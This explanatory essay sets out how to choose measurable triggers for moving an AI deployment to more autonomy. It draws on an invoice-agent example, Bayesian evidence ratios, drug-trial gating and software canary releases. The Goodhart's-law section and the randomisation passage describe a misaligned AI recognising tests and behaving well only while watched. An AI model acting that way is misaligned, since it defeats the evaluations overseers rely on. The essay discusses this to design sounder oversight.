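# Choosing the triggers that move an AI deployment to its next stage of autonomy

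## Stages, triggers and the test of whether a trigger tracks risk

Staged autonomy is the practice of releasing an AI system under close human supervision and then loosening that supervision in steps. A person first approves every action, later checks a sample, and finally intervenes only when something goes wrong. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea, which is older than today's AI, from a ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank devised for undersea teleoperation to SAE J3016, the car industry's levels of driving automation. These scales describe the steps but not when a system may take the next one. Whoever runs the system has to decide that using something measurable: revenue, number of users, time without an accident, test scores, or reviewers' assessments of its work. An unsafe system would fail on some of these measures but do as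 well as a safe one on others, because those mostly reflect how well the product sells.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a firm hands its supplier invoices to an AI agent, a language model that can act through software tools. At first the agent reads each invoice and drafts a payment, which a clerk checks and types into the bank's website. Some months later the agent gets access to the bank account and makes each payment itself once the clerk has clicked "approve". Later still, it pays anything under £500 without approval, and the clerk sees only the larger payments.

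Each of these arrangements is a stage, a period of deployment with fixed permissions, human oversight and scale. A gate is the point between two stages where the firm decides whether to advance, hold or go back. Going back to less autonomy or a smaller scale is called a rollback.

A trigger is the measured condition that opens a gate, and a complete one has five parts: a measure, a threshold, a period, a measurer and a consequence. For the invoice agent, the measure could be the share of drafts that the clerk corrects, the threshold 1%, the period three months, the measurer the firm's internal auditor, and the consequence permission to pay small invoices alone. A trigger is weaker if any part is missing. For example, the firm can wait for a lucky week if no period is set, and the team that wants the agent promoted also measures its performance if there is no separate measurer.

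*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) criticises most autonomy scales for leaving the transitions between levels unspecified, and it specifies its own. It measures performance by the correction rate, the share of outputs in a window of consecutive outputs that a person had to correct. An agent moves up a tier, one skill at a time, when its correction rate is below a set threshold and lower than it was three windows earlier, and a human has recorded an authorisation. Where a validated quality scorer exists, a set share of the outputs must also meet a minimum score. Read literally, the rule never promotes a flawless agent, because an agent that needed no corrections three windows earlier cannot show a lower rate now. A bigger problem, which Weber and Taneja raise themselves, is that a low correction rate can come from good work or from a reviewer who has stopped looking. They recommend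 occasionally adding checks to the queue to test whether the reviewer is paying attention.

Their scheme demotes a skill automatically when corrections rise past a second threshold. Other designs work similarly. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), on agents that repair computer networks, has a circuit breaker for each category of incident, so a run of failures in one category removes the agent's authority only there. *Soei* (2026), a scheme for coding agents, withdraws authority when, for example, a model upgrade worsens the agent's measurements. It seems right to promote slowly and demote quickly, because a needless promotion can lose the firm money it never recovers, while a needless demotion wastes some hours of a clerk's time.

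### Autonomy and exposure

Suppose the firm receives 200 invoices a month, the agent gets 2% of them wrong, and the clerk catches nine in ten of those errors. About 0.4 wrong payments a month get through. Removing the clerk raises that to 4. So does keeping the clerk and having the agent also handle invoices for nine sister companies of the same size, for a total of 2,000 a month. Making both changes raises it to 40.

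Removing the clerk increases autonomy, meaning there are fewer human checks. Adding the sister companies increases exposure, meaning the number of people, cases, miles or actions the system affects. Either can change without the other, and when both increase, their effects on harm multiply. The calculation also understates the harm in the case with ten companies and one clerk, because a clerk with ten times the invoices will not keep catching nine errors in ten. Growth in exposure can therefore become growth in autonomy even if nobody changes a permission, which a firm overlooks if it gates new permissions but not new customers.

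### Scales of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents by the role left to the user. At level 1, the user is an operator who directs the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2, the user is a collaborator who shares the planning and the work with the agent. At level 3, the user is a consultant who gives advice when the agent asks. At level 4, the user is an approver who clears obstacles and signs off on consequential actions. At level 5, the user is an observer who can read the logs and use an emergency switch.

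*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu, 2026) describes a clinical scale based on who authorises what. Its levels are informational support (A0), advice (A1), execution that a human confirms (A2), bounded delegated action (A3) and adaptive autonomous management (A4). The scale classifies each pairing of a task and an action, so one system can hold several levels at once. For example, it might send appointment reminders on its own but still need a doctor's signature for every dose.

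The two scales divide the invoice agent's stages differently. On Liu's scale, the three stages correspond fairly neatly to A1, A2 and A3. On the scale of Feng and colleagues, a clerk who approves every payment and a clerk who approves only the large ones are both arguably approvers, so the scale barely marks the point where payments start to go out without a person's approval. Liu calls the line between A2 and A3 the delegation boundary. It is the most important line for choosing triggers, because beyond it an error can go through without a person checking it.

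Deployed products can cross the delegation boundary without anyone giving it much thought. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five user roles to 30 widely used agents. It placed chat assistants at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 to 5. Enterprise platforms were at level 1 or 2 while a person was designing a workflow, but often at levels 3 to 5 once the workflow ran by itself on each new email or database change. HubSpot's Breeze requires approval by default, but its automatically triggered agents can run without it, so a customer may cross the boundary while filling in a template.

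Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, object to ladders because a single ladder hides the variables that matter most. They would instead record separately what a system may change, how long its goals and credentials persist, and how directly its actions affect the world. They have a point, since the £500 limit in the example is as much a part of the stage as the clerk is but has no rung of its own.

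None of these scales measures how good the model is. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision. A very capable agent can still consult its user before every step, and a weaker one can run unattended on a simple job. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) ties the allowed level to the accountability an organisation is prepared to accept. A better model therefore does not move a deployment to the next stage by itself; someone has to decide to move it and have a reason for doing so.

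### Release triggers and safeguard triggers

A release trigger grants an AI system more autonomy or scale when the system meets it, while a safeguard trigger adds duties or protections. The same measure and threshold can work for a safeguard trigger but not for a release trigger. For example, reaching a million users is a bad reason to let an agent act without approval, but a sensible reason to require its developer to pay for an outside audit.

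A safeguard trigger only has to track how much is at stake, and exposure does that well. Staufer and colleagues used size this way to help choose which agents to examine. An agent that was autonomous enough to qualify could enter their index if it had at least 10,000 searches or if its developer was worth at least a billion dollars. A release trigger, however, has to track whether the system is safe, and a system may have a million users simply because it is cheap.

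The same distinction applies to tests of ability. A high score at finding security holes in banking software is a good reason to put extra protections around a model, but not to let it control a bank account unsupervised. A company will also try hard to reach a release trigger and to stay just under a safeguard trigger, so auditors should expect the figures for the two to err in opposite directions.

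The measures fall into five families. Revenue is what customers pay for the system. User counts are the number of people or organisations that have adopted it. Incident-free time is the period, or the number of miles or cases, since something last went wrong. Capability evaluations test what a model can do, including harmful things, when testers try to get its best performance, and the closely related behaviour evaluations test what it tends to do when it has the choice. In reviews and audits, people check the system's work and often calculate a concordance rate, the share of cases in which a human reviewer agrees with the system's decision.

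All five are to some degree surrogate measures, meaning they are easy to measure and stand in for the outcome that matters. Medicine has long used surrogates, with mixed results. The five differ in how much evidence they provide about safety.

### The evidence ratio

Engineers who must show that a reactor or an aircraft is safe write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto on such arguments, calls for each piece of evidence to discriminate between the claim and its opposite. One way to check this is to compare how likely the evidence is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. For a trigger, this comparison gives the evidence ratio, which is the chance that a safe system meets the trigger divided by the chance that an unsafe one does.

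The ratio comes straight out of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Write "met" for the event that the system meets the trigger, and "safe" and "unsafe" for what the system would be at the next stage. Then

P(safe | met) = P(met | safe) × P(safe) / P(met)

P(unsafe | met) = P(met | unsafe) × P(unsafe) / P(met)

Divide the upper line by the lower. P(met) cancels, which leaves

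P(safe | met) / P(unsafe | met) = [P(met | safe) / P(met | unsafe)] × [P(safe) / P(unsafe)]

The odds that the deployment is safe after it meets the trigger equal the odds beforehand times the evidence ratio. Meeting the trigger is reassuring if the ratio is above 1, but if the ratio is exactly 1, the odds stay the same, however hard the trigger was to meet.

Suppose the next stage has a 10% chance of being unsafe, so that out of 1,000 invoice agents, 900 would be safe there and 100 unsafe. If 95% of the safe agents and 30% of the unsafe ones pass a test, it lets through 855 safe agents and 30 unsafe ones, so about 3.4% of the 885 that pass are unsafe. If 60% of both kinds reach a revenue target, it lets through 540 safe agents and 60 unsafe ones, and the risk is still 10%.

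The trigger can even select for unsafe agents. An agent that never queries an odd invoice pays suppliers faster and bothers the finance department less, so it may well sell better. If 70% of unsafe agents reach the target against 60% of safe ones, 540 safe and 70 unsafe agents pass, and the unsafe share rises from 10% to about 11.5%.

| Trigger | Safe systems that meet it | Unsafe systems that meet it | Evidence ratio | Risk if met | Risk if missed |
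|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 95% | 30% | 3.17 | 3.4% | 60.9% |
| Revenue, both sell equally | 60% | 60% | 1.00 | 10% | 10% |
| Revenue, unsafe sells better | 60% | 70% | 0.86 | 11.5% | 7.7% |

The last column shows that failing the test is strong evidence that the system is unsafe, as it should be. Missing the revenue target is weak evidence that the system is safe when unsafe systems sell better.

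Whether 3.4% is low enough depends on what the agent can do. It may be fine for payments under £500. Lowering 10% to 1% takes a ratio of 11, which is a lot to get from one measure. Two tests with ratios of 3.17 would come close, at about 1.1%, if their results were independent among safe systems and among unsafe ones, because the ratios would then multiply. Running the same test twice would not achieve this, because the results would not be independent. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) makes the related point that a second piece of evidence adds more weight the more it differs from the first.

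The 30% is the weakest number here, because there are plenty of safe systems to try a test on but no ready supply of unsafe ones. To estimate it, a firm can deliberately break the invoice agent, so that it overlooks duplicate invoices or accepts a supplier's changed bank details without a query, and count how many of the broken versions pass the test. Even a guess is better than leaving the number out, because impressive-looking evidence can have a ratio close to 1. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an example in which 520 trials without a harmful output produce a ratio of only about 1.3, when the worse system does harm once in 1,000 outputs and the better one once in 2,000.

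Revenue also tracks risk to some extent, since an agent that sends large sums to fraudsters will lose customers. But they leave after the harm, and a release trigger has to work before the harm occurs.

### Evidence about the next stage

A measure that separates good systems from bad ones today can still be the wrong one for the gate. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes the validity of evidence from its applicability to the present situation. For example, a trading agent's evaluation assumes a maximum level of market volatility. If volatility exceeds that level, the evaluation is still valid but may no longer apply, even though the model, strategy and credentials are unchanged. In Shajari's scheme, the agent can then lose authority until new evidence restores it.

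Unlike a market shock, a gate changes a deployment's conditions on purpose, usually by removing whatever kept its record clean. In the approval stage of the invoice example, the agent errs on 2% of invoices and the clerk catches nine in ten of those errors, so the bank statement shows wrong payments on 0.2%. That figure reflects the agent and the clerk together, and without the clerk the rate rises to 2%. A trigger based on wrong payments would understate the later error rate by a factor of ten, while one based on the clerk's corrections would be close, at 1.8%, provided the clerk is still reading the invoices.

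The earlier stage cannot reveal some risks at all. Once people learn that the firm pays invoices under £500 without checking them, invoices for £499 will start to arrive. Zhu and Cai hold that simulators and test environments are useful along the way, but that the final evidence has to come from the environment whose risks the deployment will bear. They would begin there with a limited real interface behind hard constraints. A low payment limit is one such constraint, and it lets the firm collect evidence about unsupervised payments while the mistakes are still small.

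Evidence also becomes outdated between gates. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Under their proposal, a change to the agent's tools or surroundings can invalidate the certificate, and the developer must then renew it. On this view, the evidence that earned an invoice agent its promotion no longer justifies that promotion once the agent runs on a different model.

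### Goodhart's law

The other condition is that the measure must remain reliable once it becomes a target. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that in monetary policy a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with later rewording this as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing that version.

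*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, which it takes from Manheim and Garrabrant, and all four can affect the clerk's correction rate. Regressional Goodhart arises because the measure and the goal correlate imperfectly, so picking the agents with the lowest correction rates partly picks the ones with lenient clerks. In extremal Goodhart, the correlation fails at the far end of the range. A fall from 5% to 1% probably reflects better drafts, while a rate of zero more likely reflects a clerk who approves everything. Causal Goodhart is the mistake of changing the measure without changing the goal, as when a manager tells clerks to let small errors go. Adversarial Goodhart is gaming the measure, such as by sending the agent easy invoices in the quarter when its correction rate is assessed.

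The damage from targeting a measure depends on how the measure's error is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the true goal plus a random discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, Goodhart's law is very weak. If extreme discrepancies are common enough, and more common than extreme values of the goal, then among the top scorers a higher score tends to mean a worse result on the goal. In that case, an extremely high score at a gate is a reason for further checks.

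Pressure on a measure lowers its evidence ratio by raising the share of unsafe systems that meet it. Suppose developers spend a year tuning their agents to the test in the table, and the pass rate rises from 30% to 80% among unsafe agents but stays at 95% among safe ones. The ratio drops from 3.17 to 1.19, and a pass now lowers the risk from 10% to only about 8.6%. This is likely to look like progress because more agents pass than before.

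Much of the pressure comes from commercial momentum, the push to expand that sales, growth, investors or competitors create, but the system under test can add to it. If a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, can recognise a test and behave well throughout, it passes as often as a safe one. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and clean tests don't change the odds that the AI is misaligned. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) works through a naive argument that instead treats the AI's behaviour as fixed. The argument starts from even odds of misalignment and assumes that a misaligned AI would misbehave on 1% of inputs, independently each time. On those assumptions, about a thousand clean tests bring the odds of misalignment below 1 in 20,000, but if the AI can recognise the tests, the odds are still even.

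## How drug trials decide who receives the drug next

Drug developers have used gates for much longer than AI developers. They also work under harsher conditions, because they can learn how a drug affects people only by giving it to people. They give it to a few, look at the results and then give it to more. US federal rules (eCFR, *Phases of an investigation*) divide this work into three phases, which usually follow one another but may overlap.

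In phase 1, researchers give the drug to about 20 to 80 patients or healthy volunteers to learn what the body does with it and which side effects appear as the dose rises. They should learn enough to design a sound phase 2 study, which tests whether the drug works in patients with the disease and identifies common short-term side effects. Phase 2 usually includes no more than several hundred patients. If the drug seems to work, researchers give it to several hundred to several thousand patients in phase 3 and weigh its benefits against its risks. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, then decides whether the company may sell it.

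Larger trials let researchers detect rarer harms. A side effect that strikes one patient in 1,000 has about an 8% chance of appearing among 80 people and a 95% chance among 3,000, an instance of what statisticians call the rule of three. Starting with 3,000 people would be irresponsible, because some new drugs harm one patient in three.

The FDA can stop a trial at any phase. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *General principles of the IND submission* (2011), it reviews participants' safety and rights in every phase, and also reviews the study's scientific quality in phases 2 and 3. FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* discusses one ground for halting a later-phase study, a design that clearly cannot meet the study's objectives. A sponsor, the company or institution responsible for a trial, can therefore lose permission for a study that poses no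 particular danger to anyone. AI deployments could use the same rule, since a stage exposes people to needless risk if it produces no evidence for deciding whether to move to the next one.

### Raising the dose

Phase 1 contains smaller gates, one for each increase in dose. Most cancer trials use the 3+3 rule, which *Dose Escalation Methods in Phase I Cancer Clinical Trials* (Le Tourneau, Lee and Siu, 2009) describes step by step. The investigators first define the dose-limiting toxicities, which are side effects bad enough to rule out a higher dose. They usually count only those in the first cycle of treatment. They base the starting dose on animal data and fix the higher doses in advance. Traditionally, the first increase doubles the dose, and later ones add 67%, 50%, 40% and then about a third.

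Three patients receive the lowest dose. If none has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next three patients get the next dose up. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the investigators raise the dose only if none of those three has a dose-limiting toxicity. If two or more patients at any dose have one, whether among three patients or six, the dose is too high. The investigators then return to the next lower dose, treat three more patients there if only three have had it, and recommend the highest dose at which no more than one patient in six had a dose-limiting toxicity.

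Suppose that a dose causes serious toxicity in 30% of patients. It can pass in two ways. Either none of the first three patients has a toxicity, or exactly one does and none of the next three:

P(pass) = 0.7³ + (3 × 0.3 × 0.7²) × 0.7³ = 0.343 + 0.441 × 0.343 ≈ 0.49

| True rate of serious toxicity | No toxicity in first three | One in first three, none in next three | Dose passes |
|---|---|---|---|
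| 10% | 72.9% | 17.7% | 90.6% |
| 20% | 51.2% | 19.7% | 70.9% |
| 30% | 34.3% | 15.1% | 49.4% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 4.7% | 17.2% |

If a toxicity rate of 10% is safe and 30% is not, the evidence ratio for a pass is 90.6/49.4, or about 1.8, which makes this a weak test. When one dose in ten is unsafe before testing, a pass lowers the risk only to 5.7%. In *Some notable properties of the standard oncology phase I design*, Hather and Mackey (2008) calculated the worst case for a whole trial, in which lower doses cause no toxicity and then the rate jumps. If doctors consider a rate of 25% unacceptable, the rule has up to a 57% chance of ending on a dose at least that toxic. Groups of four patients reduce this risk but increase the chance of settling on a dose too low to help anyone.

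Oncologists have put up with this because a bad decision at any one gate harms only a handful of patients, who have usually run out of standard treatments and whose doctors are watching them closely. A weak trigger can be good enough if the next stage is small and its harms show quickly, but it fails for slow harms. Le Tourneau and colleagues point out that most phase 1 trials capture delayed and cumulative toxicity poorly, because patients with advanced cancer do not stay in them for long. The 3+3 rule also ignores what happened at other doses, while newer designs fit a curve to the results of every patient so far. *Statistical controversies in clinical research* (Paoletti, Ezzalfani and Le Tourneau, 2015) argues for retiring the 3+3 rule.

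### One person first

On 13 March 2006, six healthy men in London became the first people to receive TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system's T cells. Two more volunteers received a placebo. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that staff started the infusions ten minutes apart. Five of the men developed a severe headache 50 to 90 minutes after their infusion, and all six had back pain within 95 minutes. Within 16 hours, all six were in intensive care with failing organs. They all survived, but one spent 21 days in intensive care.

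The sixth man got the drug at 9 a.m., an hour after the first, according to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007). Staff had treated nearly all the men by the time anyone could have noticed the first man's symptoms. A two-hour pause after the first infusion would probably have spared the other five.

Animals had tolerated the drug, and the British laboratory NIBSC later concluded that monkey studies could never have predicted the reaction. For this harm, a clean animal study had an evidence ratio of about 1. The sponsor, TeGenero, knew that such drugs can set off a large release of inflammatory signalling molecules. An immunologist, writing on the company's notepaper, called the risk low and promised close monitoring of those molecules. But under the protocol, blood went to an outside laboratory eight hours after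 the infusion, so the results could not help the doctors as the men fell ill. Monitoring cannot limit harm if the next people are exposed before the results come back.

Outside reviewers also missed the problem. The Royal Statistical Society found that the medicines regulator's medical assessor had not questioned the interval between volunteers, and that the ethics committee had not questioned a plan to dose eight people within two hours. According to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Northwick trial tragedy* (2007), the official inquiry said the men should have received the drug one at a time, with a period of observation between doses.

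In 2016, a drug trial in Rennes killed one volunteer and put five others in hospital. *EMA publishes revised guidelines to reduce risk in first-in-human clinical trials*, in The Pharmaceutical Journal, reports that EMA, the European Union's medicines agency, revised its guideline on first trials in humans the following year. Under the guideline, one person in each group normally takes the drug first, and the investigators wait and review the data against rules they wrote beforehand before treating the others. In healthy volunteers, dosing stops after one serious adverse reaction, or after severe but non-serious reactions in two people in the same group. A protocol may let the investigators lengthen a review if they see something unusual, but they need a formal amendment to shorten one. Making reviews easier to lengthen than to shorten is worth copying in AI deployments, because the people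 deciding whether to move to the next stage are nearly always under pressure to hurry.

### Fixed endpoints and stopping boundaries

By phase 3 the sponsor has spent heavily and has a strong incentive to read the data favourably. Investigators therefore name a primary endpoint in advance, the one outcome that will decide whether the drug has worked. If success on any of 20 unrelated outcomes were enough, and each had a 5% chance of looking good by luck, a useless drug would have a 64% chance of passing. An AI developer who collects many measures and picks the trigger after seeing the results has the same problem.

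Looking at one outcome many times also raises the chance of a false positive. If investigators test a useless drug at five evenly spaced points and stop as soon as the result reaches the usual 5% significance level, their chance of a false positive is about 14%. With ten looks, it is about 19%. The same arithmetic applies to a company that checks its launch data every morning.

A stopping boundary corrects for repeated looks at the data by requiring stronger evidence at the early ones. Investigators usually measure the difference between the two groups in standard errors, and a single test at the 5% level requires a difference of 1.96. With five looks, the widely used O'Brien–Fleming boundary requires 4.56 at the first, then 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04. An early result must be overwhelming to stop the trial, but the last test is only slightly stricter than a single test would be, and the total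 chance of a false positive stays at 5%. Lan and DeMets made the method more flexible by allocating the permitted error as events accumulate, so investigators need not fix the dates of the looks in advance.

An independent data and safety monitoring board usually reviews the interim results. Its members can see results by treatment group, while the patients and their doctors don't know who is taking what. They can ask for extra analyses and recommend that the trial continue, change or stop, although the sponsor normally makes the final decision. Boards treat stopping boundaries as guides, especially for harm, and may recommend stopping a trial before the results cross one.

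### Surrogates and the CAST trial

Trials that count deaths are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a surrogate that can be measured sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. Under the strict standard that Prentice (1989) proposed in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Statisticians usually break this down into four criteria: the treatment affects the surrogate, the treatment affects the true outcome, the surrogate predicts the true outcome, and knowing which treatment a patient received adds nothing to that prediction once the surrogate's value is known.

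The last criterion is the most demanding, because it excludes any effect of the drug that bypasses the surrogate. Even meeting it may not be enough, because a gate needs an effect on the surrogate to imply an effect on the true outcome. *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* shows that this criterion alone guarantees only the converse, that an effect on the true outcome implies an effect on the surrogate.

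The famous failure was in heart medicine. Heart attack survivors who have many premature heartbeats die at about four times the usual rate. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppress those beats very well. The FDA had approved both for serious rhythm disorders, and during the 1980s doctors increasingly gave them to heart attack survivors with milder ones because they believed fewer premature beats would mean fewer deaths. Starting in 1987, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that belief with both drugs and a third, moricizine.

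The investigators planned to randomise 4,400 patients, enough for a 90% chance of detecting a 30% fall in sudden deaths. Every patient first took one or more of the drugs openly. NHLBI's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, the sponsor's summary, states that only those whose premature beats fell by at least 80%, and whose runs of rapid beats fell by at least 90%, went on to the main trial. *Preliminary report* (1989) records that 1,727 of the 2,309 patients who had started by the end of March 1989, or 75%, met the standard and were randomly assigned to drug or placebo. The trial was therefore a favourable test of the surrogate, because every patient in it had already shown the improvement that doctors were aiming for.

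*The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, by DeMets and Friedman, reports that the investigators designed the trial to look only for benefit. Before the first patient enrolled, the monitoring board tightened the standard for benefit and added a matching boundary for harm, which it did not expect to use. In September 1988 the board saw 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients in one group and 19 among 571 in the other, with the groups labelled only X and Y. Those 22 deaths were about 5% of the expected events, and the board chose to wait without learning which group was which.

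The gap in deaths between the two groups widened. In March 1989 the board learned that the group with more deaths was the one taking the drugs, and it asked staff to verify the treatment codes and search the clinics for unreported deaths. In April, with 15% of the expected events recorded, it recommended stopping encainide and flecainide. The figures from the previous September, 19 against 3, would already have crossed the boundary for harm, but a search for late reports then would have changed them to 22 against 10, which would not have crossed it. An automatic rule would have stopped the trial on incomplete data, and the case for stopping would have weakened as the missing reports came in.

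In the final count, after an average of ten months, 56 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.4%), against 25 of the 743 on placebo (3.4%). Doctors had resuscitated another seven patients on the drugs and one on placebo after cardiac arrest. About one in 25 patients on the drugs died who would have lived on placebo. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) found no difference between the groups in non-fatal problems such as fainting or new heart failure, so a trigger based on less serious incidents would also have missed the danger.

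*The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) notes that earlier company data on more than 3,000 patients had shown no sign of this effect either. The likely reason is that heart attack survivors often die suddenly anyway, so without a comparison group, a death caused by a drug looks like one caused by the disease. Moricizine had been doing slightly better than placebo when the other two drugs were dropped, and the board had the trial redesigned. Everyone in the original two-week trial run took a drug, so it could not have revealed excess deaths. The redesign added a placebo group to those two weeks, during which 17 patients on moricizine and 3 on placebo had died suddenly by the end of the trial.

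Premature beats met Prentice's third criterion, because patients with few of them do live longer, but failed the fourth, because the drugs had some other, lethal effect. A clerk's correction rate could fail in the same way. If a new model wrote more convincing drafts, the clerk would correct fewer of them and more wrong payments would go out.

### Accelerated approval

Since 1992, the FDA has nevertheless granted accelerated approval to some drugs for serious diseases with poor existing treatments if the drug improves a surrogate "reasonably likely" to predict real benefit. The company may then sell the drug while it runs a confirmatory trial. This can be worthwhile for patients who would otherwise die waiting, provided that the trial confirms the benefit.

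Many cancer drugs given accelerated approval still have no confirmed clinical benefit years later. Ian Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2017 for more than five years each. Confirmatory trials had shown a clinical benefit for 20 (43%), yet the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval. Ten were off the market for that use, and seven were still waiting after a median of 6.3 years. Among conversions from 2013 to 2023, 40% were based on longer survival and 44% on the time before the cancer grew, which is often itself a surrogate measure.

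Companies lose little by delaying confirmatory trials, since they are already selling the drug. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department counted 104 accelerated approvals with unfinished confirmatory trials, of which 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date. The public insurers Medicare and Medicaid had spent over $18 billion in four years on drugs with overdue trials. Withdrawing a drug can take years even after its trial clearly fails. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

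As a trigger, accelerated approval had a measure and a threshold, but its period and consequence were weak. Congress strengthened both at the end of 2022 by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval and by giving it a faster way to withdraw approval. Before granting autonomy on provisional evidence, an AI developer should likewise start the confirmatory study and set a date when the extra permissions lapse unless the results are in.

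### How far the analogy holds

A drug stays nearly the same from phase 1 to phase 3. Biological drugs vary somewhat between batches, but investigators don't improve the formula every few weeks. AI developers do update their models that often, and each change can put the earlier evidence out of date. A developer can freeze the version for the length of a stage or repeat the relevant tests after each change. The EMA guideline suggests a workable middle course, in which the protocol lists the changes that investigators may make on their own and any other change needs new approval. Software has the advantage that a firm can restore last month's model in minutes, whereas investigators can't take back an infusion.

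Randomisation would also work well for AI deployments. The invoice firm could send a random half of its small invoices through the clerk and let the agent pay the rest alone. An auditor who doesn't know which invoices went through the clerk would then check both sets. This would measure what happens without the clerk, which the approval stage cannot do. The method works for fairly common errors, but no affordable trial would be large enough to measure the risk of a disaster expected once in a million payments. A misaligned agent, unlike a drug, might also recognise the trial and behave well during it.

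The analogy is weakest in who gets hurt. Most drugs harm the person who took them, usually with consent, so limiting the number of patients limits the damage. That makes a 3+3 gate with an evidence ratio of 1.8 tolerable. But an AI agent with a single user can defraud thousands of strangers or break into a hospital's network. Copies of one model also share its flaws, so they may all fail together, much as all six men given TGN1412 reacted to it. A small first stage is therefore safe only if it also has tight limits on what the system can reach, such as the £500 cap on payments.

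Drug sponsors also do not decide alone. A regulator and an ethics committee must approve a trial before it starts, and a monitoring board can see the results before the company does. Most AI deployments have no comparable outside review, and the firm that wants to expand also decides whether it can. The Utah pilots of AI prescribing are an exception. Outside review can miss dangers, as it did with TGN1412, but the CAST board looked for harm that the investigators had not planned to test for.

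Commercial considerations affect which drugs reach a gate, but a sales forecast does not help a drug pass it. Sponsors may abandon a good drug because too few patients would buy it or because the money has run out. TeGenero filed for insolvency four months after its trial. Before approval, there are hardly any sales to cite. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires a sponsor to get the FDA's authorisation even to charge for a drug in a trial, and the agency withdraws that authorisation if charging interferes with the drug's development. Encainide and flecainide show why popularity should not count. Doctors prescribed them more and more in the years before CAST because of the same falling counts of premature beats that had misled others.

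## How software companies widen a launch

Drug developers wait months or years between gates. Large internet companies may change their software several times a day, so their gates have to be much faster. They release a change to a small share of users, watch a few measurements for minutes or days, and then either widen the release or undo it. They can move this fast because a change is usually easy to undo.

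### Canary releases

Engineers call the small first release a canary, after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines canarying as deploying a change to part of a service for a limited time and evaluating it. The rest of the service runs the old version and serves as the control. In the paper's example, a faulty version of a web service fails on 20% of the requests it receives. If it receives only 5% of the traffic, 1% of all requests fail instead of 20%.

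Engineers compare the canary's error rate with the control's over the same hours, because a 1% failure rate barely shows on a graph of the whole service. Google also warns that comparing the whole service before and after a change is risky, because other things change in the meantime. The CAST trial needed a placebo group for the same reason. If the gap between the canary and the control is too wide, the deployment system can restore the old version without waiting for a person (automatic rollback). Otherwise the release widens in steps, perhaps from 1% of users to 5%, 25% and then everyone.

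A company usually launches a change to improve something, such as sales or time spent in an app. Guardrail metrics are measurements that must not get worse, such as crashes, failed requests and response times. Google advises ranking candidate metrics by how well they indicate problems users would notice, and using no more than about a dozen. Bad releases get through if the limits are too loose, but engineers start to ignore the canary or switch it off if they are too strict. Checking the same metrics repeatedly also produces false alarms, the problem that stopping boundaries solve in drug trials.

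Thoughtworks' *1% canary* (2018) recommends choosing the first 1% of users carefully, from across the user categories. A company that offers an AI agent's new permissions to volunteers first will probably get skilled and attentive users, and their results may make the agent look better than it would with typical users.

### Error budgets

An error budget determines whether a team may launch anything at all. It starts from the idea that perfect reliability costs more than it is worth. If a service has a target of 99.9% availability, the remaining 0.1% is its budget for failure. Over 30 days, that allows

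30 × 24 × 60 minutes × 0.001 = 43.2 minutes of downtime.

Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, counts failed requests instead. A service that receives a million requests in four weeks is allowed 1,000 failures. If a team has exceeded its budget for the preceding four weeks, it halts all releases except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent faults until the service is back within its target. Any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a written review. Thurgood attributes roughly 70% of Google's outages to changes, so halting releases removes the main cause of new outages.

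Canaries make the budget last longer. A version that fails on 20% of requests for an hour uses up 12 of the 43 minutes if it gets all the traffic, but only 36 seconds if it gets 5%. This gives product developers, who want to launch, a reason to launch carefully, which is the best feature of the design.

The rule is hardest to enforce after the worst outages. Google Cloud (2018) considers an outage that uses up a month's budget in one day. Strictly applied, the rule would stop all launches for a month. Google Cloud concedes that this "may not be acceptable" in practice and asks the team to at least slow its releases drastically.

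Error budgets also assume that some failures are tolerable and that one failure is much like another. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* names pacemakers and anti-lock brakes as exceptions to the rule that 100% is the wrong reliability target. An AI agent with access to a bank account is arguably another. If the invoice agent pays a fraudster, the bank's server processes the request promptly and reports no error, so the agent could empty the account without using any of its error budget.

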